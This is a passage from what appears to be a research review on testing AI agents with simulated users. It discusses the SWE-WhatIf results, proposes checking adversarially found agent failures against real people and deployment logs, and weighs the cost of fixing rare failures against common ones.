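For coding agents, *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) tested whether simulators respond to an agent's mistakes. It replayed 89 recorded sessions with one agent that repeated actions the original user had objected to and another that avoided them. A good simulator should make the second agent score higher. Counting ties as half, the second agent won 66.3% of comparisons with the SWE-WhatIf simulator and 51% to 56% with three other simulators, which is not reliably better than chance. When 16 developers read replays of their own sessions with three agents, 14 changed their ranking of those agents. The best agent may therefore depend on the user, so a single ranking can be misleading even if it is accurate on average.

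Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain. Developers can then report whether the agents rank the same with people. This would also work for an adversarial simulator, as long as the people's tasks include some where the search found no failure.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have tested failures found by an adversarial simulator on real people, or checked them against the logs of a deployed agent. DIAL's comparison with an A/B test used real users, but its simulator was not searching for failures.

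Testing whether failures found in simulation also happen with real people would not be especially difficult. Researchers could take 50 failures and, for each one, give 20 people the simulated customer's goal and circumstances without telling them how to behave. If the agent failed in the same way, the failure would not depend on the simulator's wording or manner. If it never failed in these 1,000 conversations, the average failure rate for such tasks would probably be below 0.3%, though a mistake that occurs once in 10,000 conversations could still go unseen. A second group could be told to behave as the simulator did, such as by giving the reason last, but to write the messages in their own words. Failures in this group alone would suggest that the agent's weakness is real but that few people trigger it. Researchers could then search deployment logs to estimate how many people do.

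### Whether rare failures deserve the effort

Developers have good reason to treat every valid failure as a defect. The airline's rules make no exception for customers who mention things in an unusual order. At 20,000 conversations a day, a mistake that occurs once in 10,000 happens about twice a day, and *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* warns that small tests miss behaviour this rare. The rate can also rise after release, for example if a traveller finds that giving her reason last gets her a refund and posts the trick online.

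However, working on failures that only improbable customers trigger leaves less time for common problems. If terse messages make the same agent fail in 1% of conversations, they cause 200 failures a day. Seshadri and colleagues warn that simulation may overemphasise the agent's errors in carrying out a task and obscure the difficulties that arise with real users. A team that fixed everything its simulator found might never notice that the agent served AAVE speakers worse. A fix can also do more harm than the original fault. If retraining the airline agent to distrust late information made it turn away one entitled customer in 1,000, the change would prevent two wrongful cancellations a day but cause 20 wrongful refusals.

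How much a failure's frequency matters depends on the repair. The airline could make the cancellation tool require a reason and reject any that the insurance does not cover. This would take little work and leave most other conversations unchanged, so it is worth doing even for a very rare mistake, especially one that makes a customer lose her ticket. Retraining affects every conversation, so developers should first find out how often the failure happens with real people.
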